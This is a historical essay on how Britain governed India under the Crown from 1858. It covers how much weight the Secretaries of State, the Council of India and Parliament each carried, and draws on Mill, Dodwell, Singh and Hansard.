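Four later ministers show how loosely knowledge and length of service were connected with the way a minister behaved.

Churchill toured India the winter before he took office in June 1885, and he held the post for seven months. In that time Britain invaded and annexed Upper Burma, and his successors faced years of guerrilla resistance there. He fits Mill's description of a minister who left before anyone could judge his decisions, although he was hardly ignorant of India by the standards of the office.

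Hamilton had been a junior minister for India in the 1870s and was Secretary of State from 1895 to 1903, longer than anyone else. His experience in London did not make him dominant. For nearly five of those years his viceroy was Lord Curzon, who, according to Dodwell, knew more about his business than any viceroy since Lawrence. Curzon claimed the right to be consulted as an equal and to appeal over the Secretary of State's head to the prime minister or the cabinet.

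Morley became Secretary of State in December 1905. He was a celebrated writer and Liberal politician with no Indian experience, and Dodwell considers him the most domineering holder of the office. He insisted that he could write directly to any official in India without the viceroy's knowledge, and he demanded the leading voice in choosing lieutenant-governors. He sent a commission to study how the Government of India could delegate more work, but barred it from asking whether the India Office interfered too much. Lord Minto, his viceroy, thought Morley's position might be legally sound but was "constitutionally" impossible. This is close to what Mill had feared, since Morley's confidence in his authority did not come from knowledge of India.

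Montagu prepared most thoroughly. He had spent about four years as a junior minister at the India Office and had travelled in India, and he returned there as Secretary of State in the winter of 1917–18 to work out constitutional reforms with the viceroy, Lord Chelmsford. Their main proposal, dyarchy, divided each provincial government between elected Indian ministers and British-appointed officials. Dodwell suspects that it owed as much to Chelmsford as to Montagu, and he gives Minto at least as much credit as Morley for the reforms of their time. He thinks abler ministers felt the limits of their knowledge more and relied more on the viceroy. Morley's treatment of Minto suggests that a minister could rely on a viceroy's ideas and still refuse to let him govern.

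Mill also expected policy to change abruptly as ministers came and went. Dodwell complains that British attempts at political reform in India lacked continuity, but he attributes this to successive viceroys, each of whom tried a different experiment. Viceroys also normally left after five years, so short terms in London were only part of the problem.

### Officials and private letters

Permanent officials gave the India Office most of its continuity. Mill's old colleague John Kaye took over the department that dealt with the princely states and the frontier and ran it until 1874. Arthur Godley was the most senior official, the permanent under-secretary, from 1883 to 1909. He worked for seven Secretaries of State, who served nine terms between them. A new minister could learn from these officials what his predecessor had decided and how the office worked.

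They were less useful as a source of knowledge about India. Godley had come from Gladstone's private office and the Inland Revenue. The office's first permanent head from the Indian civil service was Sir Thomas Holderness, in 1912. A minister had to turn to the Council of India for first-hand knowledge of the country, and outsiders did not always welcome its advice. In February 1874, The Spectator's *The Famine* blamed a "self-opinionated" group of Council members for misleading the minister about a new food shortage in Bengal.

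The minister's other main source was his private correspondence with the viceroy. Salisbury relied on it heavily in his second term, from 1874 to 1878. Dodwell quotes a memorandum by Lord Cromer, who had been private secretary to the viceroy, Lord Northbrook. Cromer thought Salisbury wanted to govern India largely through such letters, treating the viceroy much like an ambassador, and that he undervalued the opinions of British officials in India. Northbrook, who as Thomas Baring had once prepared Wood's summaries, replied that Parliament had given powers to the viceroy's council as well as to the viceroy. The practice continued after both men, and the telegraph made it easier to turn advice into instructions. In the mid-1890s Lord Elgin, as viceroy, telegraphed twice a day for orders from Sir Henry Fowler, who was new to Indian affairs and was minister for only fifteen months.

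Mill had warned that a single minister would settle business with his subordinates. The private letters bear this out in one important respect, because they let the minister and the viceroy reach an understanding before either man's council had seen the question. This weakened the obligation to argue a case in front of people with Indian experience, which Mill had valued most in the old system. But the viceroy was an unusual subordinate. He lived in India, usually for five years, and had his own officials to brief him, so he often knew much more than the minister.

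But the governor-general was seldom an expert when he arrived. Dodwell counts only three professional Indian administrators among the permanent governors-general since 1773, and describes most of the others as amateurs who, like cabinet ministers, judged expert advice by common sense. Much of the private correspondence used to govern India therefore passed between two British politicians who had both learned about the country after taking charge of it.

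## Did the Council of India check the minister or shield him?

For about thirty-five years the Council of India checked the minister more than Mill's theory implied it would. It stopped or altered several measures that a Secretary of State and his viceroy both wanted, especially measures that cost money. It had little effect on wars, and from the 1890s it lost influence over most other business too. Ministers sometimes used it to shield themselves, though less often than Mill had feared.

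*The Council of India, 1858-1919* (Singh, 1955) finds that the Council had substantial control in the nineteenth century, particularly over Indian finance, but little influence over war and imperial policy, and that its power then gradually declined. Singh read the Council's papers and the private letters of several ministers and viceroys, and disputes the earlier view that the Council was weak from the start. Historians who held that view thought Parliament had meant the Council to control the Secretary of State, but that he had gathered power into his own hands. One of them, Professor Datta, wrote that the Secretary of State could "ignore his Council on all vital matters".

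There are few detailed studies of the subject. Nobody had published a full one when Singh wrote, and *The Council of India and the Relationship between the Home and Supreme Governments* (Williams, 1966) stops at 1870. A historian who works from a committee's own records is also likely to conclude that the committee mattered. The ministers' private letters are better evidence, because they include complaints that the Council was obstructive. But a minister writing to a disappointed viceroy might well have blamed the Council for a refusal he privately agreed with.

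### Who saw the draft first

Lord Stanley, the first Secretary of State, divided the Council into three committees, as the Court of Directors had been. An official in the India Office wrote each draft despatch and sent it to the committee responsible. Stanley saw the draft only after the committee had finished with it and its members had committed themselves to a view. The members also chose their own chairmen. This arrangement was close to what Mill had asked for, and closer than the Act required. Disraeli passed on the complaint that Stanley was the minister of the Council and not of the Queen.

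Sir Charles Wood, who succeeded Lord Stanley as Secretary of State for India in June 1859, thought he was seeing Indian affairs only as the Council presented them. Before the end of the year he had reversed the order in which drafts were reviewed. The department now sent them to an under-secretary and then to Wood, who altered them as he liked before any committee saw them. The committee returned its version to him, and he decided what to put before the full Council. In 1883 he recalled that he had needed to "break in the old Directors" from being masters to being advisers.

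Wood did not need Parliament's permission for any of this. He changed office procedure, and the Council lost the first word, the power Mill valued most in the old system, after holding it for little more than a year.

Wood also raised the number of committees to six: Finance, Public Works, Military, Political, Revenue and Public. He expected each member to serve on two, and he appointed the chairmen himself. Lord Lawrence, who sat on the Council before he became viceroy, said a chairman's work took seven or eight hours a day, so at least some of the seats were not the sinecures one MP had predicted in 1858.

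Members could record their dissents in a book, which for Wood's years is, in Singh's words, "a big volume of blank sheets". Mill had expected members to give up objecting once they felt they were a nuisance, and the blank book is consistent with that. But according to Wood's private secretary, Wood talked to members individually, asked chairmen to see him about difficult papers and sometimes joined the committees' discussions, so that he could settle disagreements before anyone had written an opinion down. Wood told the Commons in 1863 that he had differed from his Council four times in four years, always on trivial matters.

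Lawrence's testimony is ambiguous in the same way. He told Sir Stafford Northcote in 1868 that in his five years on the Council he could not remember the minister lacking a majority on any important matter. He meant this as a reason to keep the Council's financial powers, since they had done no harm, but a sceptic could take it as proof that they had done nothing. The years without open disagreement cannot settle the question, because the records would look much the same whether the minister listened to the Council or the Council deferred to him. Cases in which they openly disagreed are a better test.

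### Cranborne's complaint and the Act of 1869

Lord Cranborne, the future Lord Salisbury, was the first to resent the Council openly. Within months of taking office in 1866, he asked the Attorney-General how far he could overrule it. The Duke of Argyll, a later Secretary of State, attributed this to a proposed survey for a road from Burma to China, which British commercial bodies wanted and the Council opposed. The Council eventually gave way. Cranborne complained that because nearly every measure cost something, its power over spending let members interfere in everything.

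Northcote, his successor, praised the members' help but thought some were too old and that they controlled spending proposed by the Government of India too tightly. He thought their veto was justified when the proposal came from Britain, where a minister might be under pressure to spend Indian money on British purposes, and he gave the Burma road as an example. His own bill to reform the Council ran out of parliamentary time in 1868.

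Argyll took up the task, and his bill became the Government of India Act of 1869. It made four main changes:

- New members served for ten years instead of for life. The minister could extend a member's term by five years, but had to give Parliament his reasons.
- The Secretary of State filled every vacancy, so the Council no longer elected any of its own members.
- The Crown took over the appointment of ordinary members of the viceroy's council and of the councils at Madras and Bombay, which the Secretary of State had previously made with his Council.
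- New members lost the right to a pension.

Argyll had not wanted to end elections to the Council, but Salisbury, formerly Cranborne, carried that change in the Lords by thirty-six votes. He argued that elections encouraged canvassing, and that men in the Crown's service should look only to the Crown for reward. Wood, by then Lord Halifax, replied that an independent Council helped a minister resist political pressure in England, which did not always benefit Indians.

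The peers also tried to establish what the spending veto covered. Argyll first said that it applied only to grants of money to individuals, which a minister might use to reward political friends, and that the minister was practically supreme in everything else. Later in the debates he warned that a minister could squander millions before Indians knew of it, and so had to consult his Council about any large expenditure. Salisbury pointed out that the two statements could not both be right. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Hatherley, thought the minister could give what orders he liked on high policy, whatever they cost, but was subject to the veto on other matters. He preferred to leave the exact boundary to the good sense of the people involved, and Parliament did so.

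Singh argues that the Council had more influence between 1869 and 1895 than before, contrary to the older view that this Act destroyed its independence. His best evidence comes from Salisbury's second term, from 1874 to 1878. Thirteen of the fifteen seats fell vacant, so Salisbury could choose nearly the whole Council under the rules he had fought for. He took trouble to find able men, and they gave him more difficulty than the elected members had ever given Wood.

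### When the Council won

In 1876 Lord Lytton, the new viceroy, proposed a Privy Council of India to accompany Queen Victoria's new title of Empress. Indian princes and senior officials would sit on it and advise the viceroy when he chose to summon them. Salisbury thought the aristocracy was the only class of Indians whose political support was worth seeking. He and the cabinet approved the plan privately and told the Council of India only after they had settled everything.

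The Council unanimously opposed the proposed body. Its Political Committee thought that such a body would be unwieldy and would raise hopes among its members that Britain could not satisfy. Salisbury had the legal power to overrule these objections, but the cabinet would not let the matter reach Parliament, where opponents of the proposal could demand the Council members' hostile minutes and publish them. In the end the viceroy could name certain princes and officials "Councillors of the Empress", a title with no duties.

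The Council did not win this alone. The government's law officers had advised that Lytton's original plan needed an Act of Parliament, so ministers would have had to defend it in both Houses whatever the Council did. The Council's opposition mattered because it would have made that debate much harder for ministers to win.

A year later Lytton wanted to transfer the districts along the Afghan frontier from the Punjab government to an officer who answered to him. Salisbury supported the idea and was at first confident that he could approve it over the Council's objections. He then found that the members who knew the Punjab best, including Sir Robert Montgomery and Sir William Muir, opposed it, and that most of his support came from men who hardly knew the region. He told Lytton that he could not go ahead against a hostile Council, particularly as the plan involved spending. He added that it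 would look bad in Parliament if only the "fighting element" backed them.

Under the compromise he devised, a new commissioner would report to the Punjab on civil administration and to the viceroy on foreign policy, and also to the viceroy on the government of the border whenever the viceroy thought it unsettled. The Council accepted this unanimously. Lytton thought it unworkable, and wrote of his disgust at a minister who dared not "say Boo to all these geese". The frontier did not become a separate province until 1901, under Lord Curzon.

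The veto on spending affected salaries most directly. In 1878 Lord Cranbrook, Salisbury's successor, wanted to send Sir Richard Strachey, a member of the Council, to chair a commission on famine in India. Strachey would have kept his £1,200 a year and received about £270 a month more, plus expenses. Eight members recorded dissents. Cranbrook carried the proposal only by using his own vote and his casting vote, then dropped it because he thought it would look weak in Parliament.

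In the same year the Council refused a pay rise for under-secretaries in three Indian departments, which would have cost a total of 7,200 rupees a year. It also refused to pay two temporary famine officials 50,000 rupees each, arguing that 42,000 was enough. Lytton was furious, and Cranbrook replied that the Secretary of State was "very helpless" in money matters.

These were tiny sums for the Government of India. The refusals show that the Council's veto was real, but that the Council used it most freely on matters too small for any cabinet to contest.

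### When the Council lost

The Council's first serious defeat was over the separate European army in India, which Wood abolished in 1860. The members had argued in a memorandum to the Queen that a local force was cheaper and that its officers came to know the country. Stanley had supported them, to the Queen's annoyance. A royal commission, though nearly evenly divided, had recommended a single army under the Crown, and the Queen threatened an open breach with her own minister over the issue. Wood's skill with his Council made no difference because the Queen felt so strongly.

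The Council's other major defeat of the early years was over Mysore, in southern India. British officials had run the state since 1831 on behalf of its displaced Indian ruler, and the question was whether an Indian should succeed him. In 1866 Cranborne reversed British policy and favoured keeping the dynasty, without telling the Council beforehand. Singh calls this the first time a Secretary of State had done so on a major question.

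Lytton had his revenge in 1878, when his government passed a Vernacular Press Act while most of the unofficial members of the Indian legislature were away. The Act let officials control newspapers in Indian languages. The Council in London knew nothing about it until the last moment. Its members protested at the secrecy and at the damage to a free press, but then approved the Act. They also opposed, but failed to stop, Lytton's policy in Afghanistan, where Britain went to war that November, and a cut in Indian import duties on cotton goods the following year.

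Secrecy alone does not explain the defeats. After 1874 ministers usually showed secret business to the Council's Political Committee, though the law did not require it. The members were therefore often better informed about foreign policy than Parliament had intended, but they still could not prevent wars they knew about.

After a parliamentary attack in 1879, the Secretary of State privately asked several prominent men whether the Council's financial powers should also cover secret business. Sir Henry Maine, a jurist and member of the Council, advised against it in a memorandum of November 1880. He thought that if the Council ever tried to stop a cabinet's policy by refusing money, both parties would soon combine to abolish it. The Council could therefore safely use its veto only on matters the cabinet did not greatly care about. The veto was useful there, but a poor substitute for drafting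 despatches, which had once let the directors influence every kind of ordinary business.

### Why the members stayed independent

Salisbury's nominees defied him partly because he had offended them. He preferred to settle important questions with Lytton by private letter and bring in the Council afterwards. By May 1877 he had decided this was a mistake, and he warned Lytton to keep the members informed of his plans. Singh also points to Parliament, where two former members, Lawrence in the Lords and Sir George Campbell in the Commons, could speak for the Council. Minutes of dissent were also dangerous to a minister because Parliament could ask to see them and usually did.

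Most members were also at the end of their careers and had no further favours to ask. Lytton recognised this, and in 1879 he proposed appointing officials to the Council in mid-career and then sending them back to better posts in India, so that they would have "personal inducements" to be loyal to the government. The proposal came to nothing because the Conservatives lost the election of 1880. For at least a generation, the fact that the minister had little left to offer members mattered more than who chose them, which had been Mill's main worry.

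Mill had not foreseen that the Council members' independence could deprive the minister of their knowledge. Cranbrook knew little about India and wished he had seen the country. But he told Lytton in December 1879 that he had no wish to "call in hostile physicians", so he had largely stopped consulting the members who disagreed with him. The Council was supposed to inform the minister as well as restrain him, but when the quarrels became bitter, he cut himself off from his best source of knowledge.

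### The Council as cover

Mill had warned that a Council which failed to check the minister would screen him from blame. In the large controversies of the 1870s, it exposed him to blame instead. Two members, Sir Henry Norman and Muir, wrote to the newspapers attacking Lytton's Afghan policy. Cranbrook knew that Muir was also supplying the Opposition with material, and complained, probably with some exaggeration, that every parliamentary attack on the Government of India came from leaks of this kind.

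Ministers did not try to use the Council as a shield on questions of war. In February 1879 Henry Fawcett, a Liberal MP, moved for a committee on the Council's control of Indian spending. Northcote, by then Chancellor of the Exchequer, opposed him, saying that responsibility for war, peace and major political questions must not be thrown on the Council. But he thought the government might be right to decline responsibility for irrigation works and other local matters in India.

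That concession supports Mill more than Northcote can have intended. Irrigation and other local works affected far more Indians than most debates about high policy. If the cabinet took no responsibility for such questions, they were left to fifteen officials whom nobody in India had elected and who could not speak in Parliament. Peers complained as early as 1863 that they never heard what the Council was doing.

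The Council also seems to have screened the minister over the Press Act, because the final record showed that it had approved a law whose contents and timing it disliked. The clearest case of a minister seeking cover came in 1907, during unrest in Bengal, when John Morley tried to recruit Lord Cromer, who had just retired after many years running Egypt. Morley told his viceroy that Cromer would give the Council strength and authority in the eyes of the public. Mill had described almost exactly this use of a famous name. The attempt failed because Cromer was a peer, and the Act of 1858 barred anyone who could sit in Parliament from joining the Council. Morley otherwise consulted his Council very little.

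Wood thought such cover could be good, because when a British interest pressed a minister for a concession, he could answer that his Council would not agree to the money. Mill assumed that a minister would use distinguished advisers to avoid blame for harming India, and did not consider that they might help him resist pressure to harm it. Lord Crewe, who succeeded Morley, valued expert advisers in London because he thought a minister without them would have to be a Bismarck to hold his own against the viceroy and the viceroy's officials.

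### Retired officials and Indian interests

The Council saw itself as the guardian of India's interests. That was a fair claim on salaries and the cotton duties, because Indian taxpayers would have borne the cost. Its members did not always defend the bureaucracy. In 1860 a committee of five of them recommended holding the civil service examination in India as well as in England, which would have spared Indian candidates an expensive voyage, but the government did not adopt the idea.

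The Council was less reliable when a reform threatened the arrangements under which its members had spent their careers. In the frontier dispute, some members feared that Lytton was preparing an advance into Central Asia, and events in Afghanistan soon gave them good reason. Others had served in the Punjab and did not want its government to lose territory or authority. Their local knowledge and their attachment to their old service led to the same vote, so the minister could not easily tell which had shaped their advice.

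Lytton's proposed Privy Council is harder to judge. It would have been a consultative body of princes and officials, meeting in private when the viceroy wished, and would have given most Indians no voice. But it was one of the few proposals of the period for consulting any Indians at the highest level, and the members of the Council of India, all of them British, stopped it. Singh suspects that some were jealous of honours they would not share. In Mysore, the members favoured continued British administration, and an Indian dynasty survived only because a minister acted without them.

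Lord Ripon, a Liberal who became viceroy in 1880, met the same caution when he tried to reorganise the Indian army. It was still divided into three armies, for Bengal, Madras and Bombay, each with its own commander-in-chief. The recent war had convinced him that this was inefficient, but most of the Council disagreed, and the separate armies lasted until 1895.

Distance from India made the problem worse. Sir Alfred Lyall, who joined in 1888 straight from governing a province, compared himself and his colleagues to old hulks laid up in dock. He expected to distrust his own judgement of India within a year or two. He thought a member could prevent some mischief but do little good. This was a fair description, because the Council could not initiate anything.

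Indian politicians judged the Council more harshly. The Indian National Congress, which became the main nationalist organisation, first met in December 1885, and its second resolution called for abolishing the Council as the necessary preliminary to all other reforms. The Congress would hardly have given this such priority if it had thought the Council powerless. Its demand therefore gives some support to Singh's view of the Council's influence, while suggesting that Indians who wanted change found that influence harmful.

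No Indian sat on the Council for its first forty-nine years. In 1907 Morley appointed two: Krishna Govinda Gupta, a retired member of the Indian civil service, and Syed Hussain Bilgrami, a former official of the princely state of Hyderabad. In 1914 Crewe proposed a bill guaranteeing Indians two seats, which the minister would fill from a list drawn up by unofficial members of the Indian legislatures. The Lords rejected it, partly on the argument that the Council was a body of experts and no place for politicians. Those who argued this counted experience of administering India as expertise, but not experience of living under the administration.

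### Mill's conditions in practice

Mill had listed nine conditions for an effective council. The one that Wood removed proved the most important, while some that Parliament nearly met in 1858 mattered less than Mill had thought.

| Condition | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Most members independent of the minister's choice | Elections ended in 1869 | Small at first, because Salisbury's own nominees opposed him |
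| First draft of despatches | Nearly met under Stanley, lost under Wood | Large: members could object to a policy but seldom begin one |
| Control of the office staff | Never granted, and Wood also took over the choice of committee chairmen | Probably large, since the staff drafted for the minister |
| Written reasons for overruling | Seldom needed, because ministers preferred to compromise | Large while Parliament asked for the members' dissents |
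| At least eighteen members | Fifteen, with as few as ten allowed from 1889 | No clear effect |
| Veto on spending | Kept, but never clearly defined | Strong on salaries and minor works, weak on cabinet policy |
| Regular meetings | Held weekly, with most of the work in committees | Useful, but no protection against private letters |
| Long experience of India | Kept, with shorter terms to bring in fresher knowledge | Mixed: it brought knowledge and also loyalty to old departments |
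| Advice on secret business | Usual after 1874, by custom | Slight once the cabinet had decided |

Ending elections to the Council did little damage under Salisbury, who picked strong men and then quarrelled with them. But it also left later ministers free to pick weaker ones, and by the time the Council declined, ministers had been choosing its members for more than twenty-five years. Singh may be right about the generation after 1869 but underrate the Act's longer-term effects.

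### Decline and abolition

Singh dates the Council's decline from about 1895 and attributes it to a gradual shift of government from London to India. This fits Curzon's time as viceroy and the later constitutional reforms, but not Morley's time as minister. Morley tightened London's control over India while taking more of his advice from outsiders, and the Council lost influence to him.

Morley's Act of 1907 cut members' terms to seven years and their salaries to £1,000, and required them to have left India within the previous five years. Members now had more recent knowledge of India but less time to build influence. In 1911 the government announced that it would move the capital from Calcutta to Delhi, which meant building a new city with Indian money. The members accepted this passively, and Curzon told the Lords three years later that it showed how pliant they had become. He was nevertheless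 defending the Council against Crewe's bill of 1914, which would have lengthened the list of secret subjects that a minister could handle alone. Curzon feared that the bill would turn the Council into a costly sham.

By then few people admired the Council's procedure. Edwin Montagu had studied the India Office as a junior minister and probably inspired much of Crewe's bill. In July 1917, a few days before he became Secretary of State, he told the Commons that the office's statutory organisation produced an extraordinary amount of circumlocution and red tape. He was attacking the successive committees and meetings through which the Council worked. In 1858 members of Parliament had accepted some delay in order to make a minister listen, but Montagu thought the procedure mostly caused delay.

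In 1919 a committee under Crewe recommended abolishing the Council. Parliament kept it, with eight to twelve members serving five-year terms and more Indians among them than before. When the Government of India Act of 1935 took effect in 1937, it replaced the Council with three to six advisers. The Secretary of State could generally decide whether to consult them and whether to follow their advice. However, he needed the agreement of at least half of those present at a meeting before using his powers over the pay, pensions and conditions of the civil services in India.

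## Did Parliament watch over India or neglect it?

Parliament neglected India for most of the period of Crown rule. Supporters of the change of 1858 had promised a minister accountable to Parliament, but over the next sixty years only a handful of members took a steady interest in his answers. Now and then one of them took up an Indian cause and occasionally won a vote, but ministers usually found reasons not to act on the result.

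### The inquiries before 1858

Parliament held a long inquiry before each renewal of the Company's powers, which later came every twenty years. The House of Commons' *Third Report from the Select Committee*, printed in 1832, is one part of the inquiry before the 1833 renewal. The committee heard the report's evidence between February and October 1831, and the index begins on page 857. The Lords committee that questioned Mill and Melvill in 1852 was part of the last such inquiry.

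The debates that followed could be impressive. *The Mutiny*, part of the *Cambridge History of India*, compares the bill of 1853 with the bill of 1919, which changed India's constitution much more. In 1853 the Commons spent three nights in debate before the bill came in, four on the second reading and eight in committee. Macaulay, Cobden, Bright, Disraeli and Lord John Russell all spoke. In 1919 the House gave the bill a second reading in one day, sent it to a joint committee of both Houses, and finished with it in three days in December. The joint committee did some of the work that the whole House had done in 1853, so counting the days exaggerates the decline. But few members showed any wish to examine the committee's recommendations, and only one cabinet minister besides the Secretary of State took part.

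The Company had helped to keep Parliament interested in India, because it and its servants had many friends in the Commons. After 1858 those friends no longer had a Company to defend. The fixed term of the Company's charter had also given Parliament a date by which it had to inquire into Indian affairs. Parliament had already dropped the fixed term in the Act of 1853, so the transfer to the Crown was not what ended the great inquiries, but the Act of 1858 put nothing comparable in their place.

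### The Indian budget

The Act of 1858 required the Secretary of State to lay the Indian accounts before Parliament every year, with a report on India's "moral and material progress". According to Hansard, Sir J. D. Rees, a member who wanted the discussion of the accounts put off, pointed out in June 1918 that the Act did not oblige either House to discuss them. By custom, a minister explained the accounts to the Commons in what members called the Indian budget. This custom was much older than Crown rule. *The Substance of the Speech of the Right Hon. Henry Dundas* records him opening an "East India Budget" on 16 June 1795.

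The name was misleading, because the Commons did not vote on India's taxes or spending. The House first debated a motion that the Speaker leave the chair, when a member could move an amendment on Indian policy. It then went into committee, where the minister reviewed the figures. In August 1875 these were the final accounts for the year that had ended sixteen months earlier, revised estimates for the following year, and a budget for the current year, which was already four months old.

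Few members had attended debates on India under the Company either. About a dozen were present in August 1854 when Sir Charles Wood, President of the Board of Control, made his statement, according to a news summary on Dickens Journals Online. Sir Erskine Perry told them that the attendance showed how little interest Indian affairs attracted, and that nothing could be better for India than parliamentary interference. The following year John Bright proposed that the Board change its accounting year and present the figures to Parliament every March, according to another summary there.

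Under the Crown, the Commons debate on India's accounts moved towards the end of the session. Hansard records it on 29 June in 1865 and on 5 August in 1870, when a member complained that the government was "crowning the edifice of neglect". In 1873 the debate ran over to a Saturday. Hansard records it on 27 August in 1889 and 28 August in 1895, a time of year when members had little reason to be in London except to finish the session's business.

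On 9 August 1875, Henry Fawcett, an economist and Liberal MP who admired Mill, moved that the House of Commons regret the delay in debating the Indian budget. Hansard lists the budget as the fifth item of business that day, after the third reading of the bill that authorised the year's British spending. Ministers had promised in May to take it much earlier than usual, and officials in Calcutta had worked to get the accounts to London that month. Fawcett said Indians would conclude that Parliament thought their affairs trifling. He also argued that India suffered the drawbacks of party government, since it lost its minister whenever his party fell, but received none of the benefits if the Commons did not discuss Indian business.

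Lord George Hamilton, the under-secretary, blamed the pressure of other bills. He doubted whether one Indian in a thousand knew that the Commons heard a financial statement at all. Mountstuart Grant Duff, who had held the same post under the Liberals, said that his government had once tried holding it in February and that no one extra had come. Fawcett lost the vote by 90 to 65.

Grant Duff had a motive to defend a practice he had followed himself, but his evidence is hard to dismiss. If he was right, ministers left India until August because members were not interested, and an earlier date would not have changed that. Some of the pressure for an earlier date came from people with goods to sell. Fawcett told the House that many chambers of commerce had asked for it, and that those in Lancashire wanted India to drop its import duty on English cotton goods.

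Dodwell says that the House usually discussed the Indian accounts languidly, with its thinnest attendance of the session. He thinks that usually only a handful of members of either House paid special attention to India, and that most of them were "faddists" with little influence. Hardly anyone read the annual progress reports, which he considers reasonable because all but the first few were so dry. By August 1918 the Commons had not debated an Indian budget for five years. Edwin Montagu, by then Secretary of State, had made the last four budget statements as under-secretary. He remarked, in Hansard (1918), that by tradition "a tired House of Commons" spared a few hours for India at that time of year, if it spared any.

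### Who paid the minister

The Commons could call other ministers to account each year when it voted the money for their departments, including their salaries. A member who disliked a minister's policy could propose a token cut to his salary, which obliged the minister or his deputy to defend the policy and the House to vote on it. The government could not avoid the debate because it needed the money to carry on.

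This did not work for India, because the Secretary of State and his office were paid from Indian revenue, as the Board of Control had been since Parliament arranged it in 1793. Indian taxpayers therefore paid for a minister they could not remove, while the members of Parliament who could remove him had no annual vote on his pay. In June 1893, when Lord Kimberley was Secretary of State and sat in the Lords, the Liberal Herbert Paul complained, according to Hansard, that Kimberley was beyond the Commons' control and that "they could not even curtail his salary".

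The Commons could still pass a motion of censure, and a government that lost one on India would have been in serious trouble. But such a motion needed parliamentary time, which the government largely controlled, and enough members who cared about India. The Commons voted on other departments every year, whether or not members were interested. Dodwell concludes that the Secretary of State for India, despite the special safeguards Parliament imposed in 1858, ended up freer from outside authority than any other Secretary of State.

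### Fawcett and the finance committee

The select committee on Indian finance, which the Commons first appointed in 1871, came closest to the old inquiries. Fawcett sat on it and used it to question officials about what India was paying for. In the 1873 budget debate he moved that the existing system of government "fails to secure an efficient or economical management of its finances", according to Hansard.

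The committee never finished. It took evidence on many subjects, but Fawcett said it was only at the start of its inquiry when it asked the House to reappoint it for another year. A general election followed in early 1874. In April Hamilton, for the new Conservative government, moved for a committee on a narrower subject, the Home Charges, the payments that the Government of India made in Britain. The House agreed without debate. Fawcett had lost his seat and was not there to object. Hansard records that he told the Commons in 1877 that it would look in India as if the government had ended the inquiry just when some Indians were about to give evidence.

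His figures suggest why the subject needed a longer inquiry. In 1875 he said the Home Charges had risen by a third in three years and more than doubled in twenty. The charges covered salaries, stores and the Secretary of State's establishment, and he thought a committee that examined them closely would find large savings. Hamilton disputed part of this and put much of the recent increase down to bookkeeping.

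Fawcett and Hamilton agreed that when the House took up Indian finance, it tended to be to spend money rather than save it. Fawcett complained that ministers involved the House when they wanted to spend Indian money and seldom when there was a chance of saving it. In 1875 they had no time for an early budget but found time for two bills that gave officials pensions from Indian revenue. The House had also set up a committee on compensation for certain British officers, which itself warned that appointing such committees would weaken the government's responsibility for Indian spending. Hamilton replied that most motions on India aimed at "getting money" rather than economy. If both men were right, Indian taxpayers sometimes benefited from Parliament's inattention.

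### Naoroji and the resolution of 1893

Fawcett died in 1884, and a year later the Indian National Congress met for the first time, giving Indians an organisation through which to seek Parliament's attention. In its first resolution the Congress asked for a royal commission on the working of Indian administration, and in its fourth it asked for civil service examinations to be held in India at the same time as those in England. From 1889, according to *The Government of India*, the Congress paid for a committee in London, which published a weekly journal.

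Charles Bradlaugh, the Liberal member for Northampton, became their best-known ally. He attended the Congress at Bombay in December 1889, and in 1890 he introduced a bill to put elected members on the legislative councils in India. He kept the subject before the House for little more than a year, until his death in January 1891. The government's own Act of 1892 enlarged the councils and let Indian public bodies recommend some of the councillors, but it did not grant a right of election.

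Dadabhai Naoroji, a Parsi from Bombay, had spent decades arguing that British rule was draining India of its wealth. In 1892 he won the London seat of Finsbury Central as a Liberal. On 2 June 1893 he seconded Paul's motion for simultaneous examinations. A committee of the Council of India, whose members included Perry, had recommended such examinations in 1860, and Paul took his wording from it. Fawcett had made the same proposal in 1868.

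The case for it was that since 1833 Indians could not legally be barred from office because of their religion, birthplace, descent or colour. But a candidate had to travel to London and live there, at a cost of about £1,000, just for the chance of passing. Paul said that fewer than twenty of the senior civil service's nearly one thousand members were Indians. Naoroji quoted a confidential minute in which Lord Lytton, the former viceroy, admitted that the government had at once begun "to devise means for practically evading the fulfilment" of Parliament's promise.

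George Russell, the Liberal under-secretary, opposed his own backbenchers. He argued that English schools and universities formed the character the work required, and that Indians good at examinations would not command the respect of the "warlike tribes". George Curzon, for the Conservatives, said that examinations in England were better at finding the right "ruling type of man". Egerton Allen, another member, made a more serious objection. He thought nearly all the successful candidates would be Hindus and Parsis, so a test that looked impartial would shut out most of India's peoples. Three Muslim members of an earlier commission on the public service had shared that worry, though its three Hindu members had not.

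The House passed the motion by 84 votes to 76, with about 160 of its 670 members voting. It resolved that all the examinations "heretofore held in England alone" should take place in both England and India, with identical papers and a single list of results.

The government then disposed of the resolution in stages:

1. On the following Monday Lord Randolph Churchill, a former Secretary of State, asked for another debate because a "very thin House" had passed the motion. Henry Labouchere pointed out, in Hansard, that Churchill had not troubled to come and vote against it.
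2. Gladstone, the prime minister, announced that he would refer the resolution to the Government of India. Hansard's *Indian Civil Service Examinations* records that he asked it to say how, and under what conditions, the resolution could take effect. When Arthur Balfour pressed him, he added that nothing prevented it from making any comment it liked.
3. Several members of the Council of India recorded their own opinions on this despatch, and at the end of June Russell promised, in Hansard, to publish those that differed from it.
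4. By November the Commons had received 44 petitions from India in favour, with 20,232 signatures. Hansard lists one against, which had one signature.
5. In a despatch of 19 April 1894 the government announced that it had found "insuperable objections". It told the Commons in May, according to Hansard, that it did not intend to ask the House to rescind the resolution either.

The petitions are weak evidence of Indian opinion as a whole, because educated men who might benefit had the most reason to sign. They do show that the proposal had more organised support in India than the existing system did. The low attendance in June had let a small group defeat both front benches, but it also gave ministers an excuse to ignore the result. Candidates could not sit the examination in India until 1922.

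Samuel Smith, another Liberal, asked during the budget debate of August 1894 for a full inquiry into the condition of the Indian people, their taxes and their government. His amendment, recorded in Hansard, would have revived something like the old charter inquiries. In 1895 the government appointed the narrower Welby Commission, on Indian expenditure.

### The opium votes

The campaign against opium had more support in British churches than civil service examinations had, but for a long time it achieved just as little. The Government of India controlled the production of opium in Bengal and taxed what came from the princely states. Most of the opium went to China. Hamilton told the Commons in 1875 that opium had brought in a net average of £6.6 million a year since 1866–67, when the government's total revenue was around £50 million. No Secretary of State could give up that income without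 finding new taxes.

According to the *Cambridge History*, ministers were able to disregard Commons resolutions on the opium trade in 1889 and 1891. Gladstone's government then appointed a royal commission, which in 1895 largely defended the existing system. Opponents of the trade had more success in May 1906, when the Commons condemned it without a vote. John Morley, the minister responsible, sympathised with them, and China began suppressing opium that autumn. Britain agreed to reduce Indian exports to China each year from 1908. Parliament's opinion had more effect once the minister shared it and China, the main customer, wanted to stop buying.

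### The diagnosis of 1918

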